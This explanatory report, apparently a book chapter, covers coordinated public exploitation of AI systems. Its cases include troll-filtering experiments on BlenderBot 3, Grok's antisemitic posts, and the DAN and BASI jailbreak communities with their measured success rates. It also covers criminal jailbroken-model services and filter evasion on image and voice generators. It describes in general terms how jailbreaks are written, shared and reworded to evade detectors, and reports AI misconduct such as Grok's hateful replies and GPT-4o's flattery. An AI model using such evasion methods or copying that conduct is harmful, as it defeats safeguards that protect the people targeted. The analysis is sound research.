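| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove the worst users, then suspicious examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
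| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove bad examples with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined method reduced the error from 31% to 12%, fairly close to the 8% possible with perfect knowledge. It caught 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad. Removing whole users worked less well because it also discarded the messages that trolls had labeled correctly.

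Ju and colleagues tried six methods against gaslight trolls. None did better than using all the data, and five did worse. This is the most worrying result for coordinated exploitation, because a forum's users could easily agree to act like gaslight trolls. The code words that /pol/ users adopted for Operation Google were the sort of disguised abuse that these trolls send. If such a group also gave a thumbs up whenever a bot copied them, their behavior would come close to the case that the filters handle worst.

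Each run of the test used only about 200 examples, roughly ten per user, so it had around 20 users. The trolls acted independently of one another. The researchers also checked 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, and looking at a user's whole record again found hostile messages better than judging each message alone.

### How new accounts defeat the remedy

A simpler way to limit trolls' influence is to give each user's messages the same total weight, however many they send. For example, a chatbot might have 10,000 users, 100 of them hostile. If each hostile user sends 50 messages and everyone else sends one, the hostile users supply 5,000 of the 14,900 messages, or about 34% of the data. With equal weighting, their share drops to 1%.

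The hostile users can respond by opening more accounts. If each of them has k accounts, their share is 100k / (9,900 + 100k).

| Accounts per hostile user | New accounts in total | Hostile share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 11 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 50 | 4,900 | 34% |
| 99 | 9,800 | 50% |

With 49 extra accounts each, the 100 users can have the same effect as before without writing more, because each user still sends 50 messages, one from each account. The extra accounts also weaken methods such as Soft PURR. An account with a single message has no record to check, so the developer has to judge that message on its own.

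A developer can make accounts harder to create, for example by requiring a phone number for each. This would make an attack harder, as reCAPTCHA did in the 2009 Time poll, but it would do little against a crowd that recruits more people. If a forum thread brings in 4,900 real people with one account each, the hostile share is again 34%.

### What Meta did with the data

BlenderBot 3's real users were harder to handle than a few prolific trolls would have been. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if the safeguard classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they describe as relatively arbitrary. By this measure, 26% of conversations were adversarial, and these contained 29% of everything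 people typed.

That is a little below the 34% in the example, but the cause was different. About 30% of participants were in the hostile group, and adversarial conversations were only slightly longer than the others (25 messages versus 22), so counting each user equally would have changed very little. The figures don't show whether any of these people coordinated. Many may only have been testing the bot, as people had done with Tay.

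Copying the public was a bad idea, as expected. When the researchers trained a small version of the bot on everything its users had typed, the share of its replies that an automatic judge considered good fell from 83% to 79%. The bot did better when it learned to imitate its own good replies and avoid its bad ones. For this, the researchers needed a reliable judge, and public ratings alone did not produce one:

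| Ratings used to train the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 public ratings | 80.7% |
| Public ratings without suspicious users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 ratings by paid workers | 88.8% |
| Paid ratings plus filtered public ratings | 89.2% |

Removing suspicious users improved results by only slightly more than one percentage point. The paid ratings helped much more, even though there were only a quarter as many. Meta could learn from a partly hostile public mainly because it paid other people to check what the public said.

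The hostile conversations also showed where the bot failed. The researchers tried teaching it to answer such messages with a single stock sentence suggesting another topic. The bot became very safe, but it began to use the sentence in harmless conversations too, which made it nearly useless. Only 40% of its replies were good. Zo had the same fault. The researchers then varied the sentence to fit the topic and trained the bot not to use it in harmless conversations. On the most hostile test conversations, safe replies rose from 60% to 99.6%, while the share of good replies was 90%, the same as without the safety training.

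The full-sized successor, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Of the three developers, Meta has the best claim to have learned from Tay. But the paper appeared in June 2023, ten months after BlenderBot 3's launch, too late to prevent the bad press of the first week.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when a user mentions it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) says Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

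Musk pointed to the users, writing the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. In a fuller explanation on 12 July, xAI blamed its own software. An update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instructions were active for 16 hours. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xai apologizes for groks extremist antisemitic posts*. xAI said that the update left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and that the underlying language model was not involved.

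Both users' provocation and xAI's instructions contributed to Grok's hateful replies. Grok reads posts on X before it answers, so a user can influence a reply by writing something hateful for it to respond to. Users who goaded the bot supplied some of the content, but xAI's old instructions had removed the resistance they would normally have met. Unlike a bot that has learned abuse, Grok could in principle return to normal as soon as xAI deleted those instructions.

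The evidence for this explanation comes largely from xAI and is incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the previous weekend the company had openly told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That change came before the accidental one, and both could have contributed. Czopek also points to Grok's training and the material it gathers. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected at the time that xAI had quietly started using a new model, Grok 4, and thought that a real fix would probably require retraining (Value the Markets, *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*).

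Within a few days, xAI paused the bot, removed the old instructions and added a check for hate speech before posting. Any of these could have ended the episode, so an outsider can't tell whether xAI's explanation is right from the fact that the posts stopped. The company also published Grok's new instructions on GitHub, but it had already made its instructions public before the episode, and doing so had not prevented the posts. Testing the explanation would require running the same model on the same posts with and without the old instructions.

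The evidence of coordination is weak. None of these reports identifies a thread where users named Grok as a target or shared a method before the posts began. Grok's replies were public, so anyone on X could see a shocking one and try to get another. Imitation therefore most likely explains what the users did, and many of them may have acted entirely alone. A hundred repetitions in an hour could have come from a hundred users or from a few who kept asking.

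### Learning from users since 2025

Large AI companies do train on what their users write, but with a long delay. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to train on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, and to exclude business customers' data by default. Anthropic had not generally trained its Claude models on consumer chats, but in August 2025 it began asking users whether they would allow this, and said it would keep the data of those who agreed for up to five years. In its first statement about the July posts, xAI presented learning from users as a safeguard, saying that X's millions of users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

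A delay between user feedback and retraining removes much of what made Tay fun to attack. A troll who rates a hateful reply highly sees no immediate change. The next model may arrive months later, after the company has filtered the data and mixed it with much other material, so the troll can't tell whether the rating had any effect. Without results to share, a crowd can't easily improve its methods. The delay also gives the company time to look for suspicious accounts and test the new model before release.

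These tests can fail, and ratings can do harm even without hostile users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. The company withdrew it within days. In May it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users had rated replies honestly, and many liked being agreed with. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

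A fault of this kind is also harder to remove than Tay's repeat function or Grok's old instructions, because deleting the ratings doesn't change a model already trained on them. The company has to go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did, or train again, and until then everyone who uses the model is exposed to the fault.

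## Communities that share jailbreaks, from DAN onward

Someone who finds a jailbreak sees the result immediately, and anyone who copies it can get much the same result minutes later. Online groups could therefore keep improving their jailbreaks even when chatbots did not learn from users' messages.

The best-known early example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in December Reddit users began sharing a prompt that asked it to play DAN, a character free of ChatGPT's rules. When users thought OpenAI had blocked one version, someone posted another with a higher number. DAN 5.0, from early February 2023, gave the character an imaginary supply of tokens and took some away whenever it refused a request. The versions came from different users, and nobody managed the numbering.

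### How a jailbreak circulates

Typically, one person tries different wordings until the chatbot answers something it normally refuses, then posts the prompt. Others paste it into their own sessions and report whether it works. These reports are useful because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the person who found it may have been lucky. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the main study of the early groups, found that comments under such posts were often about whether the prompt worked.

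The website Jailbreak Chat let users rank jailbreaks. Fortune (2023) reported that its founder, Alex Albert, gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums, and that visitors could add their own and vote on how well each one worked. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), users could change their votes at any time. A prompt's score could therefore fall after OpenAI blocked it, if earlier voters retried it and changed their votes.

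The maker can read the same posts and train the next version of its model to refuse the prompt. Members then reword the prompt or combine it with another, and test again.

### Who wrote the prompts

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the tags users had given the prompts.

| Where people shared them | Sources | Jailbreak prompts |
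|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 forums | 425 |
| Discord, a chat service divided into separate servers | 6 servers | 469 |
| Websites | AIPRM, FlowGPT and Jailbreak Chat | 509 |
| Published datasets | 2 datasets | 2 |

At least 803 accounts posted jailbreaks, and 632 of them did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days. They shared about nine prompts each, or about 250 altogether, which is at most 18% of the collection. The busiest, a Discord account, shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

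The researchers then compared the wording of every pair of jailbreaks and sorted similar ones into 131 groups. They call these groups "communities", though they consist of prompts, not people. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. These small groups drew on two accounts and lasted 42 days on average, while the larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and modify prompts that work, while prompts that don't spread soon disappear.

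The family that contains DAN first appears in the researchers' data on 8 January 2023, in the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTPromptGenius. This is later than DAN's real origin, probably because the jailbreaks they collected from the main ChatGPT forum begin only in February. The family involved 39 accounts. It stopped spreading after October 2023, which the researchers tentatively attribute to OpenAI's patches.

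This is good evidence that people were exchanging methods, the second-highest of the four levels of coordination. Dozens of accounts posted variants of the same text over nine months, and the posts have dates. The data can't show who copied whom, though, and one person may have used several accounts.

### How the prompts spread

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, however, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks that the researchers found each month. The main website was FlowGPT, and two of the large jailbreak families appeared only there. Its users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model, so a visitor could use the result without pasting anything.

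One family, which Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy", spread much more slowly. It began on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found Discord comments in which members asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The family lasted 159 days, so it stayed on Discord alone for about two-thirds of that time.

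Such secrecy also limits what a study can find. The researchers identified their six servers through a public directory, so any group that stayed out of it would be missing from their data.

### How well the prompts worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families. They combined each prompt with 30 questions in each of 13 categories that OpenAI's rules then restricted, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 tests. They counted an attack as successful only if the model answered the question, not if it just described the subject vaguely.

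The table gives the success rates for some of the categories on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT.

| Category | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5% | 52% | 100% |
| Malware | 9% | 64% | 100% |
| Health advice | 60% | 62% | 99% |
| Political lobbying | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| All 13 categories | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |

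The overall average of 69% overstates the typical jailbreak's effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without one. On political lobbying, the average jailbreak lowered the share of questions answered, because some prompts were so clumsy that the model refused questions it would otherwise have answered. The figures for fraud and malware are much more serious. Someone who copied the best prompt could get an answer almost every time.

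The prompts also worked on other models, though not equally well. On GPT-4 the average success rate rose from 44% to 69%, but on Google's PaLM 2 it rose only from 53% to 56%. The best prompts had success rates above 90% on all six models in the study. Five of them were above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

The researchers tried the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 to measure the effect of patching. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families.

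| Version (2023) | Large families, average | Large families, best | Small families, average | Small families, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| June | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

Jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, so OpenAI may have blocked versions of DAN less often than users claimed. However, the researchers tested the model versions that OpenAI offered to software developers, and the ChatGPT website may have had other filters.

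The November version was very different. It refused even harmless questions, such as what one plus one is, when the researchers combined them with the blocked prompts. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks themselves. If so, a group could get past it by rewording a prompt, as the DAN users had been doing. Changing a tenth of the words raised the best success rate from 48% to 86%.

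Three prompts from the small families still worked more than 80% of the time in November, and two of those came from Discord. This suggests that obscurity helped them keep working, since developers can more easily block prompts they have seen.

Users also wrote longer prompts after each major update to ChatGPT, although length had no statistically significant effect on success. Of the safeguard classifiers tested, OpenAI's moderation service reduced the success rate of the best prompts by 43 percentage points but the average rate by only 9, and two other companies' products reduced the average by 3 points or less.

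### Later measurements

Later studies found much lower success rates. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 different prompts from online groups between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord and 31% from Reddit. They altered each prompt in 71 ways, for example by translating it, and tried the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content, with rates ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

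The drop from 69% to 2% exaggerates the improvement. Many of the alterations may have ruined prompts that would have worked as written, and the researchers classed another 45% of replies as neutral, meaning partly compliant or ambiguous. Even at 2%, a prompt with 71 variants succeeds 1.4 times per model on average, though a few prompts may account for most of the successes. The paper's account of how the prompts were collected is also hard to follow, because it says 2,800 qualified for detailed assessment but reports results for only 198.

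The researchers infer that severe threats are rare in these forums, because none of the 198 prompts scored above 47 on their 100-point risk scale. But the scores could also be low because members keep their best prompts private, as the Discord users did in 2023.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed 2.2 million conversations with chatbots. It assessed the complexity of what users wrote by vocabulary, predictability and how far the text could be compressed, among other measures. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. In the one dataset that could be followed over time, replies became less toxic in June 2023 while users' behaviour stayed about the same. The paper concludes that human-written jailbreaks have reached a practical ceiling and that the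 arms race is largely a myth.

That conclusion is too strong, because they count any conversation in which both sides are toxic as a successful jailbreak. This includes users who trade insults with a chatbot but excludes those who politely obtain instructions for fraud. Their data on "jailbreaking communities" came from a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations and two public hacking events, not from the forums where users refine prompts together.

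In a 2026 comparison, the security company 0DIN tested Anthropic's models against known attacks and found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because the company lost access to Fable 5 before finishing. Models seem to have become much harder to jailbreak with known methods, but a group still needs only one working method to exploit them.

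### Reddit's ban and the move to Discord

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it in 2023. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit cited Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of the site.

Reddit did not explain how the forum had broken that rule. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reports that members exchanged tips for undressing women in photographs, and that Reddit removed a request and a fake image after WIRED asked about them. Such posts would be an obvious reason for a ban under a different rule, which covers intimate images shared without consent.

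From 15 January 2026, the terms of service of X, where Grok operates, also forbade users to jailbreak its AI systems and allowed X to close their accounts. PiunikaWeb concluded that the "free-for-all is over", but also reported that former members were already gathering on Discord. The ban probably made jailbreaks harder for casual users to find. It also moved the discussion to servers that makers and researchers can't search as easily.

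### Pliny the Liberator and BASI

One of the largest such servers is BASI, which an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator founded in May 2023. VentureBeat reports that Pliny invited other jailbreakers to pool their methods there. A year later, Pliny jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-4o within hours of its release, and OpenAI then patched the fault. In June 2026, Pliny claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

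Discord's server directory lists BASI with 53,423 members, 7,325 of them online. BASI describes itself as "the top Discord for AI jailbreaking, red-teaming, and prompt engineering". Jailbreaking and red-teaming differ in whether the system's owner has agreed to it, but a single member may well do both.

Pliny also belongs to BT6, a smaller collective of 28 vetted members. In an interview with Latent Space, Pliny and a fellow member, John V, presented their work as liberating AI and described AI makers' safeguards as "security theater". Pliny publishes jailbreaks openly, unlike the Discord users who asked one another to keep theirs secret.

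BASI exists to exchange methods, but its size is weak evidence of how many people do so. In the 2023 data, nearly four in five accounts that posted a jailbreak posted only one, and many more people presumably only read. When a jailbreak appears under Pliny's name, an outsider usually can't tell whether one person found it or members of the server helped.

### Kriminal.ai and the market for jailbreaks

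Criminals also sell access to jailbroken models. In February 2025 someone on the criminal forum BreachForums offered a tool that ran on Grok with instructions to bypass its safeguards, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. By 2026 the same kind of product had an ordinary public website.

Kriminal.ai advertised an AI with no filters and denied that it was a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model. In August 2026, ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, showed that it was, as SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported. Kriminal forwarded its customers' questions to Grok and added the same block of instructions to every request. Paid plans cost $12.99 to $99 a month, payable in cryptocurrency, and the features included help writing exploits and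 inventing false identities.

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* gives strong evidence that Grok powered the site. The code sent to every visitor's browser named xAI as the main provider of answers, next to a link to the page where the operators topped up their credit. The code also mentioned models from Mistral and Meta, and the site offered Anthropic's Claude for long documents, though ThreatDown could not tell how Kriminal obtained it. When the researchers asked the chatbot, it said it was Grok 4. ThreatDown rightly treats this as weaker evidence, and the code lists versions of Grok 3 instead.

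Kriminal was probably small. Its site listed 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of eight per user. Even the cheapest paid plan allowed about 200 a month. The usage figures may be invented, but an operator would have little reason to understate them.

Kriminal's operators wrote or copied one jailbreak, and everyone who paid used it without having to see it or coordinate with other customers. ThreatDown does not say where the jailbreak came from, so nothing connects Kriminal directly to Reddit or BASI.

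ThreatDown argues that such a service is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only part of it. Cloudflare, for example, sees web traffic, and the payment company sees a payment but not what it was for. However, xAI received the questions and the jailbreak together. It could search for the jailbreak's exact text and close the accounts that sent it, at least until the operators reworded it or opened new accounts.

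Other sellers offer the jailbreaks themselves, or models that don't need them. In June 2026, ZeroFox found a Telegram user who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, though this is hard to check. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service that could write malware. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face whose publishers advertised them as free of safeguards, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days.

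Buyers mostly seem to want help with routine work. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals were using AI mainly to speed up familiar tasks, such as drafting phishing messages, and had not taken up the fully autonomous hacking that had been expected.

### The case for sharing jailbreaks, and the reply

Pliny and other jailbreakers say they expose safeguards that are weaker than the models' makers admit. The tests on the 2023 models support this claim. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to refuse questions about fraud, and it refused 99% of them until someone added an effective jailbreak prompt. Publishing the prompts also seems to have helped OpenAI block them, since the November 2023 version resisted widely shared families of prompts better than obscure ones.

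Another defence is freedom of information. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed chatbot users and found that wanting specific information was about as common a reason for trying to get round a refusal as entertainment or curiosity about the system's limits. Some refusals are hard to justify. OpenAI's restricted categories in 2023 included legal, financial and health advice, and someone who wanted to understand a diagnosis could reasonably resent a refusal.

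This defence would be stronger if people shared jailbreaks that unblocked only such subjects. The most effective prompts in the 2023 study were universal jailbreaks, so the same text that helped a patient also helped a fraudster. Whoever posts one publicly cannot control who uses it.

Critics reply that the communities give methods to people who would never have found them alone. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025) says that circulating working exploits makes misuse easier. Creo and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that ordinary users rarely get beyond simple attempts. If so, the main danger is that an expert develops something better and everyone else copies it. Kriminal's prices also support the critics' view, because people who could easily jailbreak Grok themselves would have little reason to pay $12.99 a month.

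The thousands of models without safeguards weaken this reply, since a determined criminal can download one instead of using a jailbreak. But the most capable models cannot be downloaded, so a shared jailbreak for them still gives people something they could not easily get elsewhere.

Whether publishing a jailbreak does any good also depends on how quickly the maker responds. DAN was circulating by December 2022, but GPT-3.5 did not resist most prompts of its kind until November 2023. For most of a year, publication helped anyone who wanted to copy the prompts and did little visible good. Jailbreakers could have reported the same weakness privately to OpenAI, which could fix it, but they might reasonably doubt that a company would hurry to fix a fault the public couldn't see.

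## Image and voice generators, from 4chan to Grok

An offensive chatbot reply mainly embarrasses the company that made the chatbot. A fake picture or recording of a real person can do far more harm, and the person harmed may never have used the system. Anyone who saves the file can share it without the conversation that produced it, and the company can't recall those copies even if it later fixes the generator.

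### ElevenLabs, January 2023

In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs released a free test version of a voice-cloning tool that could read any text in a person's voice after a user uploaded about a minute of that person's speech. On 29 January, 4chan users posted clips of what sounded like celebrities making racist and violent remarks. In one, a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*.

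Cox, who broke the story for Vice's technology site Motherboard, connected the clips to ElevenLabs through a 4chan post that contained many of them and a link to the tool. This evidence was circumstantial, but on Monday the company acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", without identifying them.

Users also exchanged methods. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) describes 4chan guides to using the tool, finding suitable recordings and getting around the limits on free use. The tool had almost no safeguards to defeat, so the guides mostly saved newcomers time. The Verge's reporters cloned Joe Biden's voice in seconds and made it announce an invasion of Russia. Neither report quotes a call to act or counts the participants. Many of the clips were harmless imitations of video-game characters and YouTubers.

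ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip to the account that made it, but this helps little if the account is free and anonymous. According to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, the company blamed such accounts for the abuse and restricted cloning to paying customers, but admitted this would not always prevent it. A year later, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible, and Fortune (2024) noted that users by then needed a credit card to clone a voice. A political consultant later admitted commissioning the calls. The payment requirement had probably deterred pranksters more than people with a specific aim and money to spend.

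ElevenLabs has since added a block on cloning celebrities' voices and says it red-teams its models before release. Such a block doesn't protect people who aren't famous, because a filter built to detect celebrities' voices wouldn't recognise theirs.

### Bing Image Creator, October 2023

The evidence of coordination is much stronger for the racist images that 4chan users made with Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's free picture generator. On 3 October 2023 Microsoft gave all its users DALL-E 3, a new image model from OpenAI, about a week after giving it to a selected group. By 5 October a 4chan thread contained an invitation to make propaganda "for fun" and the instruction "MAKE, EDIT, SHARE", according to 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*. The thread linked to a guide with instructions to add captions to the images and post them on Telegram, Twitter and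 Instagram.

This was an explicit call, the highest of the four levels of coordination. The images included antisemitic caricatures and pictures that blamed Jews for the 9/11 attacks.

The size of the campaign is less certain, though its threads lasted longer than Operation Google. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) found 254 posts on /pol/ since 1 October that mentioned Image Creator's web address. Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media, later counted hundreds of posts sharing the link, with more than 100,000 replies between them. Many replies appeared to contain an AI image, but one person can reply many times, and nobody measured how many of the images reached people outside 4chan.

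Bellingcat also tested the safeguards. One appeared to be a list of forbidden words, and another checked the finished picture before the user saw it. The list caught well-known terms but often missed more specific names for the same things, so a user with some knowledge of history could get around it. Users on /pol/ discussed the moderation and shared what they learned.

Three rival generators accepted the same test request, so Bing's filters were not unusually lax. Bellingcat was more worried by DALL-E 3's ability to draw complicated scenes that the other models muddled and to reproduce company logos accurately. One 4chan user generated a realistic poster for a fake Pixar film about the Holocaust, with Disney's logo on it. If a model improves but its filter does not, each filter failure does more damage.

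Microsoft replied that it had large teams working on safety and was adding guardrails. Media Matters found the threads still active after the companies had promised to deal with the problem.

### The images of Taylor Swift, January 2024

Three months later, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post was viewed 47 million times and stayed up for about 17 hours, according to The Star's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024). X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. Her fans organised too, flooding the site with ordinary pictures of her to make the fakes harder to find.

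The origin of the images was disputed at first. 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group and then also to 4chan, and SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that other outlets had repeated the Telegram claim without confirming it. In February, the research company Graphika traced the images to a 4chan thread. The dates in the New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) fit this account.

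| Date in January 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | First sexual AI image of Swift in the 4chan thread |
| 15 | Images appear on a website for sexualised pictures of celebrities |
| 17 | Images appear on Telegram |
| 18 | Images appear on X |
| 25 | X removes the post with 47 million views |

The thread was part of a recurring challenge to make sexual pictures of famous women despite the filters on commercial generators. Users were asked to share "tips and tricks to find new ways to bypass filters" and wished good luck. They complimented one another's pictures and asked for the prompts that produced them. One complained of getting a picture of a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of a nude.

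The thread is very good evidence that people coordinated to make the images, but it provides little evidence of how they spread. The pictures stayed mostly out of sight for 11 or 12 days, and most of the people who later shared them on X had probably never seen the thread. Graphika analyst Cristina López G. told CBS News that Swift wasn't the group's most frequent target (*Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*). The other women it targeted got far less attention.

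It is less clear which generator made the pictures. The thread mentioned DALL-E, Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer, a design tool that also produced pictures from text. OpenAI denied that its tools had been used. Microsoft said it was investigating but never publicly settled the question. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, Microsoft tightened Designer's safeguards after the outlet reported that people in the Telegram channel were using it.

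The change had some effect. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes users who complained that the tool was "toast now" and drew only generic women when asked for particular celebrities. These complaints are better evidence than a company's statement because the users had reason to keep trying, but the complaints covered only one tool. López G. warned that the group saw each new restriction as another obstacle to beat.

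By 2026, some 4chan users no longer needed to get past a company's filters because they could run image models on their own computers. *Abusing Athletes* (López G., 2026) found that they used such models, adapted with small downloadable files, to make sexual images of five female athletes during that year's Winter Olympics. No company sees these requests, so none can block them or close the user's account. Stricter filters on the main generators probably made the abuse less convenient for beginners and encouraged committed users to move elsewhere.

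### Storm-2139

Others made a business of evading image filters. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network's members misused customers' accounts to reach AI services, including Microsoft's, and sold access to other people.

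Microsoft divides the network into three groups:

- Creators built the tools.
- Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several prices.
- Users made the images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities.

The sellers also gave their customers detailed instructions for producing forbidden content, so, as with Kriminal.ai, customers did not have to discover the methods themselves. The abuse also harmed the women in the pictures and the owners of the accounts the network had misused.

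A judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) notes that the filings became public on 10 January 2025. On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police in several countries.

Most of this account comes from Microsoft, which brought the case, but the members' reactions support parts of it. In their channels, they speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed one another, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails from people who appeared to be members. One sender claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users, but the sender was accusing a rival and had reason to exaggerate.

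Seizing the site disrupted the business and helped Microsoft identify people who had been anonymous. It is less clear whether anyone has been punished. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports prison sentences in a separate case about password-stealing tools, but for Storm-2139 it mentions only the seizure and its effect on the group's income.

### Grok and the undressing of people on X

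Storm-2139's customers paid for the kind of pictures that Grok later produced in public for anyone who asked. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any picture on the site with Grok. People began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes children, with requests to undress them. Grok posted the results under the original photographs, where the women and their followers could see them.

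xAI had already had a warning. In August 2025 The Verge reported that Grok's picture and video generator had produced explicit material of Taylor Swift from an innocuous request.

The best-known estimate of the volume comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, in *Grok Floods X with Sexualized Images*. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed about 65% of the sample as sexualised, which corresponds to 3 million images in 11 days. In the sample, 101 sexualised images appeared to show children. Scaled up, this gives:

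(101 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Researchers estimated that there were 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. They also had to judge age from appearance. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says there were "at least" 23,000, but that figure is an estimate, not a minimum. Even 19,000 would be more than 1,700 images a day.

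The 3 million figure calls for more caution because the group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It also did not examine the requests, so it could not say how many of the pictures were edits of real photographs or how many people had agreed to them. The New York Times produced a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women among 4.4 million images posted in nine days, but it did not count men or children. The Times estimate comes to about 200,000 images a day and the group's to about 270,000, so the two are roughly similar in scale.

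### How the requests spread

Jailbreaks on Discord reach people who joined a server to find them, but on X the request, the photograph and the picture Grok generated appeared together in the feeds of people who weren't looking for them. A reader could learn the method at a glance and try it on someone else a few seconds later.

Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, reported that the trend seemed to begin with adult performers who asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves for advertising. Others then asked Grok to do the same to photographs of women who had not consented. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* says simply that users "discovered" what Grok could do with ordinary photographs.

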